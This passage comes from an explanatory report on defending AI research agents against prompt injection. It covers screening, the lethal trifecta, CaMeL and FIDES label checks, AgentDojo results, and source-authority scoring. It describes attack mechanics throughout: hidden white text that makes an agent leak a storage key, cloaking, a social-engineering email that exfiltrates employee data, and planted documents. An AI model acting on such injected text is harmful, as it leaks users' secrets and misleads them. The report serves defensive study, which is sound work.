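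1. The agent runs normally and proposes a tool call.
2. The software runs the model again with the same tool results, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one that shouldn't require any tools.
3. It stores any tool calls from this second run.
4. If the agent's proposed call closely resembles a stored one, the software raises an alarm.

In the compression example, the white text might lead the agent to fetch an address containing the storage key. The second run would probably propose the same fetch even though it wasn't given the question about compression, so the calls would match. The second run may reach the attacker's task sooner because it has no other task, so the software stores its calls for comparison. The software doesn't raise an alarm just because the second run uses a tool, since the real agent may have ignored the injection.

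This method needs an extra model run at every step, and it is unlikely to detect a page that influences the agent's research. If a forum post leads the agent to search for a little-known library, that search still depends on the user's question, so the extra run would be unlikely to make it.

### Comparing a page with what people see

Most planted instructions are invisible to visitors, so a screening tool can look for hidden text without judging what the words mean. It opens the page in a browser, records the visible text, and compares it with the text extracted for the agent. Any words found only in the extracted text need an explanation.

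In Saxton's bin-collection test, this comparison would have exposed the three hidden instructions that reached the model, but not the visible note. For PDFs, comparing the machine-readable layer with an image of the page would have revealed Howard's sixth algebra problem. But web designers also hide menus until someone clicks on them and add hidden labels for screen readers, so a pipeline that treated all hidden text as hostile would raise many false alarms.

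Some sites use cloaking, which means they send agents a different page from the one people see. If the planted text is visible on the agents' page, the comparison finds no difference, because the browser and the extractor both read that page. To catch this, the pipeline would have to fetch the page again with a request that looked like an ordinary visitor's, and some sites might recognise that request too.

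### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 1 page in 1,000 is hostile, and a screen catches 95% of hostile pages but also flags 1% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 pages, it flags 95 of the 100 hostile ones and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are real.

The result depends heavily on the two rates developers are least likely to know. The last row below uses the rate Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl.

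| Hostile pages | Clean pages flagged | Real alarms per 100,000 pages | False alarms per 100,000 pages | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 124,000 | 1% | 0.8 | 1,000 | 0.08% |

A screen with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about two clean pages in a research run of 200 pages. Liu and colleagues warn that developers may abandon a detector that raises too many false alarms. Some companies accept false alarms on purpose. Anthropic's classifiers for preventing misuse of its Fable 5 model, for instance, also block requests that Anthropic knows are probably harmless, to leave a margin of safety. A research pipeline can accept a similar margin only if a false alarm does little damage, which depends on what happens to the flagged page.

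### What to do with a flagged page

The simplest response is to drop the page, which stops the injection but also discards information the agent may need. Help Net Security reports that an agent protected by PromptGuard, a detector that throws out whatever it flags, completed only 16% of its users' tasks under one attack. Attackers could also exploit the screen to suppress a source. Someone who dislikes a benchmark could post an obvious injection in the comments below it, and the screen would remove the benchmark from the agent's evidence.

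A pipeline can instead remove the suspicious passage and keep the rest. This suits hidden text, because comparing it with the rendered page shows which words to remove. It works less well when a classifier flags a whole page without identifying the passage. The pipeline should keep a record of what it removed, since an attempt to manipulate AI readers may be a reason to doubt the page's other claims, at least if the site's owner was responsible.

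The third option is to give the page to a quarantined reader, a model that has no tools and returns only restricted output. For a page about compression libraries, the output could be a form with fields for the library's name, its version, the measured speed and the test files. The form has no field for an instruction to fetch a web address, but a false speed would still fit. The extra model run adds little computation if the pipeline uses it only for flagged pages.

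For research, a sensible default is to strip hidden passages, read other flagged pages in quarantine, and drop a page only when better sources cover the same facts. A page flagged by mistake then requires one extra model run and may lose some detail. When Anthropic's classifiers detect an attack, the system instead adjusts Claude's behaviour.

### When screening means detecting lies

OpenAI itself raises a serious objection to screens. In its experience, the most effective attacks increasingly resemble the tricks that fraudsters use on people. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such attack on ChatGPT, a polite email about a company restructuring. The email described sending an employee's details to an outside address as a routine compliance step that was already authorised. The attack worked half the time in tests where the user asked for deep research on the day's emails.

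This email contains no obvious command for a screen to detect. The screen would have to determine whether the company really has such a compliance system, which the email doesn't show. OpenAI concludes that spotting a fully developed attack becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The problem is worse for a research agent, because its screen would have to determine whether a stranger's claims about a product are true before the agent had done the research.

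Defenders of screening reply that it is only one of several layers. OpenAI still trains and monitors its models, although it also argues for limiting the damage a deceived agent can do. How much an extra layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same attacks as the others. Suppose training misses 5 attacks in 100 and a screen misses 10 in 100. About 1 attack in 200 gets through both if their mistakes are unrelated, but all 5 in 100 get through if the attacks that fool the model also fool the screen. Persuasive text could well fool both when the screen is also a language model.

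The companies' own tests support the reply for only some screens. When Guo and colleagues used a second copy of their trained model to check its responses, human attackers' success rate fell from 11.7% to 7.1%. Other additions, such as repeating the original instructions after the outside text, reduced the trained model's ability more than they increased its resistance. Anthropic's first safeguards for its browser agent reduced an automated attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, whereas the improved version reduced it to 1.4%.

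## The case for limiting what outside text can cause

Some attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded even after the company improved its safeguards. Engineers who want to limit what outside text can cause assume that such attacks will sometimes mislead the model, however well it is trained, and design the surrounding software so that a misled model can do little harm.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distrusts products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% "is very much a failing grade". An attacker can keep rewording an attack until one version gets through. Rewording doesn't help against a fixed limit enforced by ordinary software, such as a rule that the agent can only email people in the user's address book.

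### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison advises users never to give one agent all three of the following, a combination he calls the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry data out

The agent in the compression example has all three. It can read the team's notes, which contain the storage key. It also reads web pages written by strangers and can fetch any web address. If any one of the three were missing, an attacker could not use the white text to steal the key.

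Users often create the combination by accident when they connect tools from different suppliers. GitHub's official tool server had all three capabilities by itself, since it could read public issues that anyone can file, read private repositories, and publish proposed changes. Vendors have usually responded to such discoveries by blocking the route through which data could leave, but no vendor can do that for a set of tools that users have combined themselves.

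The trifecta only describes data theft. An agent with no private data can still delete files or install an attacker's software. OpenAI uses a broader test called source-and-sink analysis in its March 2026 post on agent design. The attacker needs both a source (any way to influence the agent) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous when untrusted text influences it). Sending a message, following a link and calling a tool can all be sinks.

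OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie, and a few will make threats. The worker's employer sets rules but expects that someone will eventually get around them, so its software also caps refunds. OpenAI recommends that developers ask what controls a person in the agent's position would be under, then build those. In ChatGPT, for example, software checks whether a link or search would pass on information from the conversation. If it would, the software either asks the user or blocks it.

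### Separating planning from reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the principle behind most of these designs. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings.

Willison had proposed one way to do this in April 2023, the dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and calls the tools, but never receives outside text. A second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as "$summary-1", and the privileged model can use that name to have the software display the output to the user without reading it itself.

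Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a flaw in this pattern. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans to read the notes, extract the address, fetch the document and send it. The plan is sound, but hostile text in the notes can make the quarantined reader return the attacker's address, and the agent then sends the document there. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a similar leak, in which the reader copies private notes into a reply that the agent already planned to send.

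### Writing the program first

The DeepMind researchers published their solution, CaMeL, in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

1. The privileged model, which has seen only the request, writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined reader extract an address, and sends the reminder there.
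2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and attaches tags to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), these record where the value came from and who may read it.
3. The address inherits the email's tags because the reader extracted it from the email.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy for sending email requires a trusted recipient, so the interpreter asks the user to approve an unfamiliar address.

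Hostile text in the email can still change the address, but it can't add a step to the program or remove the tag that shows where the address came from.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that this design requires developers to document the format of a tool's output in advance, because the privileged model has to write code that handles the output before it has seen any. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. CaMeL's designers listed this as a limitation, along with the risk that users who see too many approval requests will start approving everything.

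The interpreter's tracking can have gaps too. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found one in CaMeL. A program can set a variable to "rich" at the start and change it only if a private account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never marks the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose security guarantees have computer-checked proofs covering any program the agent writes.

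### Labels on data and rules on tools

CaMeL's privileged model plans once, while Microsoft's FIDES lets its planner choose each step as the work proceeds. FIDES uses trust labels to limit what the planner can do (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

Each piece of data has a label with two parts. Integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and confidentiality is either public (P) or secret (S). The labels have an order, written T ⊑ U and P ⊑ S, in which the later value is the more restrictive. If a program or model produces z from the inputs x₁, …, xₙ, then

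label(z) = label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

where ⊔ takes the more restrictive value for each part separately. The result therefore has the lowest integrity and the highest confidentiality found among the inputs. For example, a summary of a private note and a public web page is untrusted and secret: (T, S) ⊔ (U, P) = (U, S). A language model's output takes the label of its whole context, because the software can't tell which parts of the context influenced it.

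Developers can replace the labels "public" and "secret" with a list of permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both.

Before every tool call, the software compares labels with the tool's policy. Let ℓ be the label of the context in which the planner chose tool f, and let ℓᵢ be the label of the call's i-th argument. The call goes ahead only if

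ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every i

where π_f and each πᵢ are the most restrictive labels the policy accepts. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, say that two policies are enough for most practical cases:

- *Trusted action.* The agent may take a consequential action only if it made the decision in a trusted context and the arguments that matter are trusted.
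- *Permitted flow.* The agent may send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

Under these policies, a plain agent is soon restricted in what it can do, because one web page makes its whole context untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing any result with a more restrictive label in a variable whose contents are hidden from the planner. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined reader answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, but tighter restrictions then apply.

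Sometimes the planner needs only one fact, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. The quarantined reader can then return just yes or no, and developers may decide to let the planner act on that answer because a yes or no cannot contain an instruction.

### Other designs for narrower jobs

The dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL's approach are two of the six designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. The other four suit agents with more limited jobs:

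- *Action selector.* The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer service chatbot could work this way.
- *Plan then execute.* The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading anything. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, hostile text in the calendar can change the body of the email but not the recipient.
- *Map-reduce.* A separate reader handles each document and returns something restricted, such as a number or a yes or no. Another step combines the answers.
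- *Context minimisation.* The software deletes text that the model no longer needs. For instance, it can turn a customer's message into a database query and delete the message before the model writes its reply.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so they suggest building agents that can do less.

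### Which actions the rules would block

In the compression example, the engineer's request is trusted and public, the team's notes are trusted and secret, and all web pages are untrusted and public. Suppose the developers apply the trusted-action policy to installing software and the permitted-flow policy to searches and page fetches, which can carry data out. The table shows what would happen if a plain agent read everything into one context, starting with the web pages.

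| What the agent tries to do | Label at that point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search for compression benchmarks | Trusted, public | Allowed |
| Follow a link from the forum post | Untrusted, public | Allowed, because it has no secrets to leak |
| Read the notes, then fetch the address containing the key | Untrusted, secret | Blocked, because the site may not read the notes |
| Run an ordinary search after reading the notes | Untrusted, secret | Blocked, because the query could contain something from the notes |
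| Install the recommended library | Untrusted, secret | Blocked unless the engineer approves |
| Tell the engineer that the little-known library is "40% faster" | Untrusted, secret | Allowed, because the engineer may read the notes |

The software stops the theft without having to recognise the white text as an attack. It also blocks a harmless search, because the label doesn't show whether the query contains a secret. With FIDES, the notes could stay in a variable while the planner searched, and a quarantined reader could compare the notes with the results at the end. The planner would have to search without knowing what servers the company uses, unless the engineer had included that in the request.

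Kolluri and colleagues also allow an agent to send private data if it decided to do so in a trusted context, which makes sense when a user asks it to email a private file. In the compression example, this looser policy would allow a search containing the key if the agent read the notes before any web page.

The last row shows an untrusted claim reaching the engineer without breaking any rule, which matters more for a research agent than for one that pays bills.

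### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these systems on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The original version has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 629 security tests that each pair a task with an attacker's goal, such as obtaining a security code. The hostile text is in an email, file or web page that the agent has to read for its task. A newer version has over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

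Debenedetti and colleagues use ordinary programs to check outcomes, such as whether money has moved. They avoided using a language model for this because an injection might fool it too. They measure how many tasks an agent completes with and without attacks, and how often the attacker succeeds.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The percentages below show tasks completed when there was no attack.

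| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks in separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Plain agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Averaged across the four settings, label checks cut the plain agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. Many of the remaining failures were by design. Several banking tasks, for instance, involve following instructions in a file, which the labels are meant to prevent. In other failures, GPT-4o confused variable names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the plain agent with checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

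The zeros depend on two choices. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels matched the attacks perfectly. A company would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. The researchers also left out some attacks that AgentDojo counts as successful, including ones that only altered text.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's results on AgentDojo as stopping nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. Later tests found a larger drop in task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL, which stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 and let a few attacks through. CaMeL was a competitor to that system, and adapting it may have reduced the number of tasks it completed, but Garby and colleagues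 also found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

Some of that loss in task completion may be avoidable. Garby and colleagues built an agent that completed about as many banking tasks with its checks on as CaMeL did with its checks off. Attacks on their agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) extended the approach to agents that remember earlier work. If an agent saves an invoice containing an attacker's account number, the harm may not come until the user later asks the agent to pay it. Saved data keeps its label, and the planner sees only a description of the data. Software checks the whole plan before any tool runs. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but label checks cut the completion rate from 53% to 29%. On a version of the benchmark with linked requests, 0.2% of attacks succeeded. The same labels could help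 with the "remember this company" prompts that Microsoft found, provided the software didn't treat a prefilled prompt as the user's own words.

Kolluri and colleagues think these comparisons are unfair to label checks, because many real agents without such checks need a person to approve every consequential action. They therefore counted the tasks each agent could finish without any approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the plain agent finished 24% of tasks and FIDES finished 50%. Their own system, PRUDENTIA, finished 59%, partly because its planner is given the policies and can avoid steps that would break them.

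PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If an email contains ten tasks for the agent, the user approves the email once instead of approving each action. This reduces fatigue, but if the user overlooks one hostile line, the agent will treat the attacker's text as trusted. The advantage is smaller for a research agent that only searches and reads, since it rarely needs approval.

The extra model calls can use many tokens, the units of text a model processes. In tests on agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that a version of CaMeL added 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent used, while a version of FIDES added 29.6 times as many. FIDES added more because it sent the full history to the planner at every step.

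### When the plan depends on the reading

The most serious objection is that nobody can plan research completely in advance, because each round of reading shapes the next. An agent with a fixed plan can't follow up a surprising result, but if the plan can change, planted pages may steer it, as Pan and colleagues showed. In both cases, a false claim can reach the report. Luo and colleagues say a research agent does most of its harm through its reports, because it mostly just reads the web.

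Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested the first part of this objection in *AgentDyn*. They judged that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan as it works. Costa and colleagues put about 20 in a similar category, so the count depends on the definition, but most of the tasks are predictable on either count. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that all require replanning and include a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in.

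CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four main models tested, and no attack succeeded against it. An undefended agent using GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks, and 38% of attacks against it succeeded. With the same model, DRIFT, a system that starts with a plan but can approve changes to it, completed 30%, and 0.8% of attacks succeeded. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, completed 55%, and 9% of attacks succeeded.

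These results support the objection to fixed plans, but the test put CaMeL at a disadvantage and was easy for the trained model. Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask for confirmation, which CaMeL would normally do when a policy blocks an action. They also used one generic attack and acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models.

Labels can block legitimate work even when the plan is flexible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an agent that needs to follow outside documentation. An agent installing a compression library, for example, would normally follow the project's installation guide, but the guide is an untrusted web page.

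The second part of the objection is that, in a two-model system, hostile text can still make the quarantined reader's answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the reader return an empty summary. They treat the agent's reply to its user as inconsequential, so the software doesn't check it. That is reasonable for an assistant whose main risks are payments and leaks, but a research agent's reply is its whole product. A stricter policy could require every claim in the report to come from trusted data, but the report would be almost empty if all web pages were untrusted.

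OpenAI's refund comparison has the same weakness. A company can cap refunds because it knows what each one costs, but it can't cap the damage from a bad recommendation, which may do no harm or may lead an engineer to install malware on every server.

### Limits without a fixed plan

A system can limit what outside text causes without holding the agent to a fixed plan. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the agent writes its actions as small programs, and software rejects any program that would break the developer's policy. After seeing a result, the agent can write another program, which has to obey the same policy or a stricter one. This system completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL did.

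In their main example, a developer wants an agent to compile a bibliography using only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The tool that writes to the bibliography accepts only a special type of record, and only the tool that fetches entries from DBLP can create one. The agent can search, sort and filter freely, but it can't add a reference it has made up. This protects part of the report itself, although the agent could still choose irrelevant papers.

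Map-reduce also partly protects conclusions. If a separate reader extracts the figures from each page, the page with white text can spoil its own entry but can't change how another reader interprets the *lzbench* results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this design for an agent that suggests products. The design doesn't stop an attacker from publishing several pages that agree, or from writing a false number on one page.

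Defenders of limits can also reply that a false report is easier to correct than the theft of a key. The engineer can check the recommendation before installing anything, but nobody can take back a key once an attacker has it. This reply assumes that the engineer will check. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that approval requests show where the data came from, so the engineer might see that the case for a library rests on one anonymous forum post.

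For this to work, the software must record more than whether data is trusted. With only two integrity values, the *lzbench* results and the forum post get the same label because both come from the public web. To distinguish them, the label would have to reflect who could have written each page and whether anyone had checked it.

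## The case for judging sources by who could have written them

Supporters of judging sources argue that a research agent's main task is deciding what to believe, so it should classify each source before counting its content as evidence. A source's class depends on who can write on the page and how anyone checks what they write.

*AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to start with the publisher instead of the text. The paper studies software that collects reports of new cyberattacks. These reports often contain facts that nobody can check yet. An attacker can easily copy their format and vocabulary, but a publisher's standing is harder to copy. The same reasoning applies to the sentence praising an invented restaurant in Austin, because it was on a page where anyone could have put it.

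### Seven classes and their uses

A workable scheme needs only a few classes, each with a rule about what the agent may do with the source.

| Class | Who can write there | What an agent may use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Official record | A government body, court, regulator or standards organisation | Facts that the body decides or records, such as a law or a published standard |
| Reviewed paper | Researchers whose work other researchers have examined | Findings, with the conditions of the experiment |
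| Preprint | Researchers, usually before any review | Findings, with a note that they may be unreviewed |
| Edited news | Journalists who answer to an editor | Events and statements; for technical claims, a route to the original document |
| Vendor page | The company or project behind a product | The product's own versions, prices and licence, but not a comparison with rivals unless another source supports it |
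| User-generated page | Anyone with an account | Leads and first-hand experience, but never the only support for a recommendation |
| Unknown domain | Whoever registered the address | Leads only, until the agent learns who runs the site or confirms the claim elsewhere |

The last three classes resemble the less credible pages that models have to pick out in *RAGCap-Bench* (2025), a test of skills that research agents need. Its examples are promotional company websites, sites where any user can upload content, and unofficial or unverified sites.

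The rules have to prevent too much caution as well as too much trust. Under the grading criteria in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), an agent fails if it states a confident conclusion from low-authority sources when it has found no authoritative one. It also fails if it lets poor sources weaken a conclusion that good sources agree on, or if it hedges about a well-supported fact.

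Software should assign a source's class based on who controls the page and ignore what the page claims about itself. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes an attack on older models in which the planted documents include endorsements from authorities to seem more convincing. A model that judged credibility from the text would rate these documents as more credible because of the endorsements.

A single web address can also contain several classes of source. A newspaper article has an editor, but the comments below it may not. A software project controls its documentation on GitHub, but strangers can write in its issue tracker. The retrieval software therefore has to classify the part of the page that contains the claim, or it would give a stranger's comment the same standing as the newspaper's article.

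A source's class is also weak evidence of whether a particular claim is true. The *lzbench* results are on GitHub, where anyone can publish, so a crude rule based on the domain would put them in the same class as the forum post about the "40% faster" library. The benchmark deserves more weight because anyone can repeat its measurements, and an agent can learn that only by examining the support for the claim.

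### How hard it is to plant text

Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, rate publishers by what they call the content-injection barrier, which is the difficulty of publishing something under that publisher's name. They apply it to the citations in AI search answers about political parties:

1. Software checks whether the cited domain belongs to the party in the question. If so, the page is a primary source.
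2. For other pages, two AI models identify the kind of publisher from the web address and the domain's registration record. A person decides when the models disagree.
3. Rival parties' sites form a separate group. Every other kind of publisher gets a low, medium or high barrier.

Platforms such as Reddit and personal sites have low barriers because anyone can publish there. News organisations and other companies have medium barriers because they have editorial processes, though they may have their own interests. Universities and governments have high barriers.

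Mochizuki and colleagues put 280 questions about Japanese and US parties to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, five times each. For Japanese parties, about 60% of each model's citations went to the party's own site. For US parties, the share was 44% for GPT-5, 28% for Claude and 27% for Gemini. In their summary, they say low-barrier sources account for about 30% of citations, but that figure is for Gemini on US questions. Gemini's share was 20% on Japanese questions, and GPT-5's was 7%.

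These shares show where an attacker might get in, but the researchers did not plant any content to test whether an attack would work. They also compared the sentences in each answer with those in the cited pages. Low-barrier pages tended to match the answers less closely, so counting citations may overstate the influence of these pages. A related paper, *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026), adds user profiles to the method because an assistant may cite different publishers for different people.

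The barrier measures how hard it is for an outsider to plant text, so it helps little when the publisher has a motive to slant it. Few strangers can edit a software company's website, but the company can freely praise its own product there. Mochizuki and colleagues partly accept this point. They want answers about a party's policy to rely more on the party's own site, but answers about a product to also draw on reviews by other people. A source's class therefore has to reflect the publisher's interest in the claim as well as the barrier.

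The same risk can remain even when most sources are credible. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that most of the sources chat assistants cited were highly credible, and only 0.7% of Perplexity's were not credible. But an attacker may need just one page, and that page can be on a site with a good reputation.

### How well models judge sources unaided

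Most research agents let the model judge which sources are credible. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether models revise their answers more when a source is reliable. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as a country's ratio of teachers to pupils in a given year. Then they told it that a named news site had given a figure, which was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three, and asked again. The 132 news sites varied in popularity and reliability, and the researchers measured reliability with a score that combines several rating systems.

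Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, the models did little better than chance at shifting their estimates further for the more reliable site. A site's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. Newer and larger models were better at accepting figures that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable sources. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so the result may not hold for the models of late 2026, but it gives no reason to expect greater capability alone to solve the problem.

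In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found clearer preferences when they compared different kinds of source. They gave 13 open models two conflicting facts about an invented person, place or product, each from an invented source, so the models could not rely on what they already knew. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users.

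The two results are compatible. Models seem to recognise that a government agency differs from an anonymous account, but they barely distinguish a good news site from a bad one. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), a set of artificial websites for testing agents, leaves out sites of medium credibility because models in pilot runs similarly struggled to tell them from the others.

Models do better when ranking sources is a separate task. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) asked five small open models to rank websites by authority and compared the rankings with Google's old public PageRank scores. The best correlation was 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The models usually ranked sites better from the domain name alone than with page text added, though the text helped when two sites had similar authority.

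Yao and colleagues then used these judgements to choose what a model reads. They collected 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, with ten web pages for each, deliberately chosen from a mix of high- and low-authority sites. One model answered 58% of the questions correctly when it read all ten pages, 77% when it read only the page from the most authoritative site, and 52% when it read only the page most relevant to the question. The gain may be smaller on ordinary search results, which aren't selected to include low-authority sites.

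This suggests a simple change to a research agent, in which software can look up the classes of well-known sites, ask a model to classify the rest from their addresses and registration records, and attach each site's class before the main model reads any text. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that models judged better when told to rate a source's reliability before answering.

### Scores based on links

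A class is the same for every document in it, while a link-based score can rank documents individually. PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, treats a link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that have many votes themselves. Jia and colleagues use it to score a collection of documents for their system AuthRank:

α(dᵢ) = (1 − β)/n + β × Σⱼ (wⱼᵢ / Σₖ wⱼₖ) × α(dⱼ)

α(dᵢ) is the authority of document i, and n is the number of documents. The first sum covers every document j that cites document i. The weight of that citation is wⱼᵢ, and Σₖ wⱼₖ is the total weight of the citations in document j. The constant β is 0.85.

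In a collection of 300 documents, one that nobody cites gets only the first term, 0.15/300 = 0.0005. A document with a score of 0.01 that cites two others equally adds 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00425 to each. One citation from a respected document like this one therefore adds more than eight times the minimum score.

Security reports rarely cite each other explicitly, and a citation may be there to refute the earlier work. Jia and colleagues therefore use a language model to estimate how far a newer document continues the discussion in an older one, and treat the estimate as a weighted citation. They lower the scores of old documents and raise the scores of documents by authors with a good record. For each question, the system picks the most relevant passages, then keeps the half with the highest authority. Selecting for relevance first stops a high-authority but irrelevant document from displacing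 a useful one.

With one to five planted documents per question, AuthRank improved a model's accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases. In a separate demonstration, the researchers planted a blog post that called a dangerous web address harmless. The model repeated the claim when it didn't have the scores, but when it had them, it answered that it did not know because it had found no reliable source on the subject.

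The method has a serious drawback. An honest researcher who is first to report a new threat also has no citations, so the score suppresses the most valuable report along with the planted one. Jia and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They also assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the score. An attacker who knew could publish one document and then several follow-ups that appear to build on it.

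Link scores measure prominence, which is only a rough substitute for reliability. Yao and colleagues point out that a respected specialist blog may have a lower PageRank than a mainstream news aggregator, and that some official websites score badly because few people link to them. For most research agents, a link score is better for ordering documents within a class than for replacing the class.

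### Three sources, or one source three times

People often trust a claim more when several sources repeat it. How much more they should trust it depends on whether the sources are independent of one another.

Suppose an agent gives a claim a 20% chance of being true before it reads anything. That is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that each source is three times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. This number is the source's likelihood ratio. For independent sources, Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios:

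odds after reading = odds before reading × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

Three independent sources raise the odds to 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75, a probability of 6.75/7.75, or about 87%. If two of the three copied the first, they add no evidence, so the odds are only 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, a probability of 0.75/1.75, or about 43%. An agent that mistakes copies for independent sources will think the claim very likely when it is probably false.

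The ratio depends on the class of source. An anonymous post praising a product might have a ratio of only 1.2, because promoters write such posts whether or not the product is good. Three independent posts like this would raise the probability that the product is good from 20% to only about 30%.

Models appear to make this mistake with copies. Schuster and colleagues gave models one fact from a government agency and a conflicting one from a social media user. When they showed the user's version twice under the same username, every model switched to preferring it. When they instead showed that version once, with two different users' names above it, the models still preferred the government's version. The models responded more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it.

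An instruction to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. The researchers then trained one small model to give the same answer with and without the repetition. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. They tested only short multiple-choice questions, so a model that reasons through a long report might behave differently.

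Software can remove some of the problem before the model reads anything by grouping pages that share unusual wording, cite the same press release or give the same figure to the same decimal place, and then counting each group once. This works best against honest copying, because an attacker can word several pages differently and still make them seem to confirm each other. Luo and colleagues warn that agreement between web sources does not necessarily mean a claim is true.

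### Answering from each page separately

Independence also matters when the model reads the pages. RobustRAG, the system in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), separates passages as the map-reduce design does. A model answers the question separately from each passage or small group of passages, and the system then combines the answers.

For a question with a fixed set of answers, the system can take a vote across the pages it retrieves. Suppose it reads ten pages about which of several libraries is fastest, and an attacker can get up to two pages into the results. Two planted pages would push out the two lowest-ranked ones, leaving eight genuine pages. The result is certified if nothing the attacker puts in the two planted pages could change it.

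| Votes from the eight honest pages | Lead | After two planted votes for B | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 5, B 2, C 1 | 3 | A 5, B 4 | Yes |
| A 4, B 2, C 2 | 2 | A 4, B 4 | No |
| A 4, B 3, C 1 | 1 | A 4, B 5 | No |

The winner's lead among the honest pages must be larger than the number of planted pages. Developers can check this on test questions where they know which pages are honest. In live use, they can't tell which votes are honest, and each planted vote may have replaced one for the runner-up, so the visible lead must be more than twice the number of planted pages, or more than four in this example.

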